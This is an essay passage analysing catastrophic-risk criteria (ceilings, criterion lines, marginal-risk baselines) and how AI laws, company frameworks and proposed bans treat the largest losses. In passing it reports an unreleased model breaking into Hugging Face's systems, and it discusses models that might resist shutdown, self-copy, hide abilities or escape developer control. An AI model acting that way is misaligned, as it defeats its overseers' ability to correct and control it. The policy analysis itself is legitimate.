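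Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that the condition about gains holds in most real disputes. He writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes, all of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to eliminate each one, it might have nothing left to address extremely bad outcomes with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

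**The extended line**, used as a limit, gives the same result as prohibition, since both options exceed it by a factor of tens of millions. Used as a ranking, it favours refusing the system. If the risks are spread evenly over the century, refusal exceeds the line by a factor of 50 million and approval by a factor of 80 million. Supporters of the line can therefore still give advice when no option passes, but only by using it to find the least bad option rather than as a limit. That advice depends on the risk estimates. If the chance that the system kills everyone were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the ranking would be reversed, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten.

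Someone who thinks the criterion is undefined for losses above the ceiling has to compare the options in another way, and several philosophers and lawyers have proposed how. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues for precautions against the worst outcomes partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and because politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. In a later essay, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer these questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting would be imprudent.

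In *A Climate of Risk*, Hartzell-Nichols proposes a precautionary principle for catastrophes only. To apply it, officials gather all the available evidence, assess likelihoods under different scenarios, list every possible precaution and name who is responsible for taking each one. In the example, the list might include a narrower AI system that helps to design vaccines but cannot act on its own. This option could remove the dilemma, but officials would miss it if they considered only whether to refuse or allow the original system.

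Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which a rule fails if it recommends both for and against the same precaution. A ban on anything that might conceivably kill more than 1,000 people fails because accepting the AI system and refusing it both carry that risk, so the ban forbids both. Steel would keep the safety target but require stronger evidence of danger until the rule gave consistent advice. That stricter standard could work against caution about AI. Pandemics have killed millions of people and no AI system has, so the rule might exclude the danger from AI before it excluded the danger from pandemics.

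A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes the book for never defining "catastrophe". Steel counts climate change as catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm, but he does not count a carbon tax that costs a few per cent of the world's output. The reviewer sees no clear basis for comparing the two. A ceiling would at least provide a definition. Officials could use it to decide when to begin a careful comparison, though not which option to choose.

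### Dangers that rise before they fall

A technology's effects on other risks may take much longer than a century to appear. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation as depending on the level of technology. Some advances raise that chance, such as tools for engineering pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. Long-term survival depends on the sum of these yearly chances rather than the highest of them.

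Suppose a society stops developing technology and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe every year. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 5,000. Another society keeps developing technology, faces a 1 in 200 chance every year for 50 years, and then becomes almost perfectly safe. It has a 78 per cent chance of surviving those 50 years. A limit on yearly frequency would favour the first society, although the second is far more likely to survive.

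Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for survival should usually favour faster development. They argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But their conclusion holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero, and in their simplest model all technologies speed up together. Their work does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safer.

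They also consider technologies that are dangerous to develop, where each new one is like an experiment that might end in disaster. Stopping can then reduce the total risk by avoiding the most dangerous experiments, while going faster may only make the same risks arrive sooner. The danger of people losing control of a new AI system seems closer to this case. If so, a government could accept that stagnation is dangerous and still refuse to allow that system.

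### Splitting one hazard into many

A ceiling applies to one accident at a time, so an operator may be able to meet it by dividing a hazard into smaller parts. Suppose a gas store could kill 2,000 people with a frequency of 10 in a billion per year, which is ten times Hong Kong's limit. The operator replaces it with four stores in different districts, each able to kill 500 people at the same frequency. The expected deaths remain 0.00002 a year, but each new store is below the lower sloping line, so it needs no further safety measures.

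Using four separate stores can be a legitimate way to meet the ceiling, which is there to prevent disasters with more than 1,000 deaths. Four separate stores do prevent them, and a city can cope better with 500 deaths than with 2,000. But if one earthquake could burst all four, an accident with 2,000 deaths is still possible, and the operator has to show that its frequency is below 1 in a billion per year.

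On a larger scale, splitting a hazard across many sites can hide a serious total. A single site that could kill a million people with a frequency of 1 in a million per year has one expected death a year and exceeds the ceiling's limit by a factor of 1,000. Divided into 2,000 independent sites that could each kill 500 people at that frequency, the hazard still has one expected death a year. Each site has half the frequency that the upper line permits, but if a regulator assessed all the sites as one system, their combined frequency would be 1,000 times too high. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator assesses the sites separately or together. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object to criterion lines in general because they can give inconsistent judgements.

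For AI, it may be unclear what counts as one accident. If a faulty update to a medical system causes one death in each of 5,000 hospitals, a regulator could count 5,000 small accidents or one accident with 5,000 deaths. Counting all deaths from the same cause as one accident would put the update above the ceiling, so a company couldn't pass just because its product was widely used and the deaths were spread across many hospitals.

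That definition doesn't cover a system that kills 100,000 patients a year through unrelated mistakes, because no single cause kills more than 1,000. The system would exceed the sloping line, but only if the regulator assessed the whole service rather than each hospital separately. A limit on the expected deaths from all copies of a system would apply however the company divided the service.

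## How AI laws and company rules treat the largest losses

None of the main AI laws, company policies or proposed bans limits expected deaths, and none contains a criterion line. Most of the laws and policies describe a loss that triggers a duty, but set no limit on how likely that loss may be. The proposed bans mostly forbid a kind of system or use, regardless of how many people it might kill.

### Laws that begin at 50 deaths

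California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder if a person did it.

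SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and add that it is legally unclear what would count as one. The law sets no limit on how risky a released model can be.

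The figure of 50 is the minimum for a legal category that has no upper limit. The same duties and maximum fine apply to a model that could kill 51 people and to one that could kill a million. Hong Kong has a similar minimum, its 25-tonne threshold for LPG, but unlike California it then compares the store's risk with a graph that includes a maximum death toll.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to an incident with 60 deaths, and another has the same chance of contributing to one with six million. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 60,000 a year. SB 53 gives both developers the same duties and lets each decide how much risk to accept. Both models would fail Hong Kong's criteria, the first by a factor of 600 and the second by a factor of 10 million.

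A minimum keeps ordinary products out of the law, and legislators can agree on one without agreeing on a tolerable frequency. Publication also gives outsiders something to criticise. But the definition leaves gaps at large death tolls as well as small ones. It excludes a medical system that kills 100,000 patients a year through unrelated mistakes, because no single incident causes more than 50 deaths. It would probably also exclude a faulty update that kills 5,000 people at once, because an ordinary malfunction is not on the list.

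New York's RAISE Act came closer to setting a limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court could have treated the same probability as reasonable for 100 deaths and unreasonable for a million, although the bill gave no figures for deciding which risks were unreasonable. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that modelled it on California's law, which has no such ban.

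Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires signatories to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. The criteria must include tiers based on what the model can do, but estimates of risk are optional. The Code does not specify a death toll or a probability.

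This is close to the third view, on which the largest losses need a separate decision, except that here the company makes that decision. The EU's AI Office can question the company's reasoning, but it has no official figure to compare its criteria with. In the fuel depot case, by contrast, Hong Kong's highest court could hold the Airport Authority to a graph the government had drawn.

### What companies call catastrophic

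The death tolls that AI companies cite range from a hundred to several million. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives no general figure and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. For new biological and chemical weapons, it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed about seven million people by official counts.

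These figures show which losses each company worries about, but not how much risk of them it will tolerate. Two companies could adopt OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if one accepted a 1 in 10 chance per year of an accident with 2,000 deaths and the other accepted only a 1 in a million chance. The first would be accepting 200 expected deaths a year and the second 0.002.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked for stated tolerances in the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise their decisions. Each of these four areas counted equally. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

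| | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 5% (Cohere) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |

Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. No company stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, and none documented how it had set one. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to bypass them.

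The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria from industries with decades more practice. They also scored only what companies had written down, so the scores can't show whether a company is more careful than its framework suggests or ignores it. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. None of this weakens the finding about tolerances much, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

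Companies could probably do better by learning from one another. A framework that combined the strongest practice found at any company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas, so a company that wanted to state a proper risk tolerance would find little to copy from its competitors.

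Companies often describe probabilities in words instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected as "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

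The change of rating is useful because readers can see from it that the company has become more worried. But one reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another could take it to mean 1 in a million, a thousandfold difference in expected deaths.

### Limits on what a model can do

The thresholds that change a company's behaviour are based on AI ability rather than deaths. These capability thresholds trigger safeguards or a halt when AI reaches a certain level of ability. One of Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. Another applies when AI at least doubles the rate of progress in AI.

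Developers prefer such thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before anyone is hurt, while estimates of how often it will cause a catastrophe are very imprecise. A threshold can also trigger safeguards early, whereas a company might not have a credible estimate of the death toll until people have died.

But risk depends on who uses a model and how many people do, as well as on the model's ability. Suppose model A is above a capability threshold and raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Only vetted researchers can use it, and about once in ten years one of them attempts an attack. Model B is below the threshold and raises the chance by only 1 in 100,000, but anyone can use it, and 1,000 people a year attempt an attack.

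| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Above | Below |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Added attacks per year | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Model B adds a hundred times as many attacks as model A, but only model A triggers extra safeguards. Careful developers could consider the number of users as well as the model's ability, but Stelling and colleagues found that most don't. Of the 12 frameworks, 10 scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring risk factors outside the model, such as attackers' abilities.

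Crossing a capability threshold also has different consequences from crossing a ceiling. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing.

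On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later, it released the model to the public with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

The threshold made OpenAI add safeguards, as the company intended, and those safeguards may have greatly reduced the risk. But the framework allowed OpenAI to go beyond its highest level if the company judged its safeguards good enough. A ceiling would have required OpenAI to show that the largest losses were impossible or extremely rare. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that models are reaching its critical levels, and after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging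 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Companies write their own thresholds and can revise them as a model approaches them. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would not cross it if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend doesn't show. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could do most AI research without triggering the safeguards if other sources of progress were declining.

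xAI's case is harder to defend. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company dropped its draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version, published in August 2025. A model xAI had released the month before exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Companies' commitments to halt are weaker than their thresholds suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50 per cent, for having a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level, but its framework did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it had expanded its framework to cover models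 that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. But the company describes its thresholds for this danger as exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting the risk.

### How marginal risk raises the total

Several company policies rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as the existing risk from other companies' models. Until 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the company then changed its framework to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Meta promises to stop development if safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise doesn't cover dangers that other models already pose.

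Anthropic made a similar change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

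The argument for this change is that the public faces the combined risk from all AI companies. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious objection to applying a ceiling to one company at a time, because a limit that only careful companies observe could leave the total risk unchanged or even raise it.

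But a rule based on marginal risk has no limit on the total. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in a billion per year, and a company may release any model that raises the total by no more than 10 per cent. After n releases at the maximum, the yearly chance is

0.000000001 × 1.1^n

| Releases | Total chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| 25 | about 1 in 92 million per year |
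| 50 | about 1 in 8.5 million per year |
| 75 | about 1 in 790,000 per year |
| 100 | about 1 in 73,000 per year |

Every release meets the rule because the baseline includes all earlier releases. A limit of 1 in 100 million on the total would have stopped the 25th. If the industry released 25 such models a year, the total would pass 1 in a million within three years.

A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can cross it even if it adds nothing beyond competitors' latest products. The company uses the moving baseline when it decides whether to go ahead despite a high risk across the industry.

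The moving baseline can also lead every company to leave a danger in place. Suppose two companies offer models that give the same help to someone planning an attack, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. If only one company adds safeguards, attackers switch to the other model and the chance stays the same. If both do, it falls to 1 in 100,000. In a marginal analysis, each company's own safeguards achieve nothing, although together they would make an attack a hundred times less likely.

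The argument from competitors is much weaker for loss of control. An attacker needs only one dangerous model, but each model that might escape its developer is a separate danger, and other companies' models don't make it any safer. If 20 companies each run a model with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes in a given year is about 1 in 500.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If the company relies on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish an account of its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This resembles the public record that a separate decision would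 need on the third view, but the policy sets no level of total risk at which the board and trust would have to refuse.

SB 53 puts the same idea into law. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can find substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model. The last condition matters because it keeps one company's model from becoming part of the baseline for the next.

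### Bans and red lines

The clearest AI counterparts to prohibition are proposals that governments have not adopted. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement. The call left governments to choose the red lines, but its organisers gave examples such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or letting AI systems copy or greatly improve themselves without human approval.

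Some of these lines don't require anyone to estimate tiny probabilities. Inspectors could in principle check whether a government has given a machine authority to launch a missile. Self-copying is harder to check, because someone has to decide how to test for the ability and what to do if a model hides it. The main practical objection to the call is that a country that refuses to sign, or cheats, might gain an advantage over those that comply.

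The "Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations", published by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, are more detailed. They cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and advise companies and governments to set thresholds with a margin of safety instead of waiting for perfect data. They build on AI companies' 2024 commitment in Seoul to identify risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That phrase makes the recommendations less strict than "intolerable" suggests, because a model above the threshold may still go ahead once someone judges its safeguards adequate. The outcome therefore depends on who makes that judgment.

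The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go furthest, but it is not law. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. The bill does not need a maximum death toll because its supporters think such systems are too dangerous to build, much as Perrow thought of nuclear power.

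Banning precursors gives the bill a margin of safety, because developers have to stop before they reach superintelligence. Critics mainly object that the bill would criminalise AI systems that exist today, as the magazine Reason argued in November. A broad list of banned traits forbids useful products that may never become dangerous, but narrowing it might let developers pass the last safe stopping point.

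In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects any halt as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He accepts that people can never reduce the risks to zero. He thinks the right choices can make them very small, but gives no figure. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

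Amodei proposes slowing down instead, with laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. The wait could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

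Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If self-improvement took six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. The comparison is fair if each generation carries a fixed risk, because delay then postpones the risk without reducing it. It is less fair if developers use the time to find faults and are willing to cancel a model that has them, but a 14-day wait does not require them to do either.

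### The rules side by side

None of these rules resembles the extended line, which needs a permitted frequency for each death toll. Only the proposals by Russell and others include such numbers. The company entries below describe Anthropic's July 2026 policy and, for the other companies, the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| Rule | Named loss | Stated probability | Consequence | Nearest view |
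|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Undefined region |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None ("unreasonable risk") | No release | Undefined region, decided case by case |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | None required | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Undefined region |
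| Anthropic | For new biological and chemical weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 | None | Safeguards and risk reports; delay depends on competitors | Undefined region |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Stronger safeguards; a halt at the Critical level if they fall short | Undefined region |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | None | Safeguards at set capability levels | Undefined region |
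| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | None | Halt if safeguards fail and the model "uniquely" enables the outcome | Prohibition, relative to a baseline |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None | May shut the system down | Undefined region |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | No figure | None | International ban on agreed uses and behaviours | Prohibition |
| Berkeley recommendations | Thresholds for eight kinds of risk | No single figure | Intolerable unless safeguards are adequate | Prohibition, with exceptions |
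| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | No figure | None | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Prohibition |
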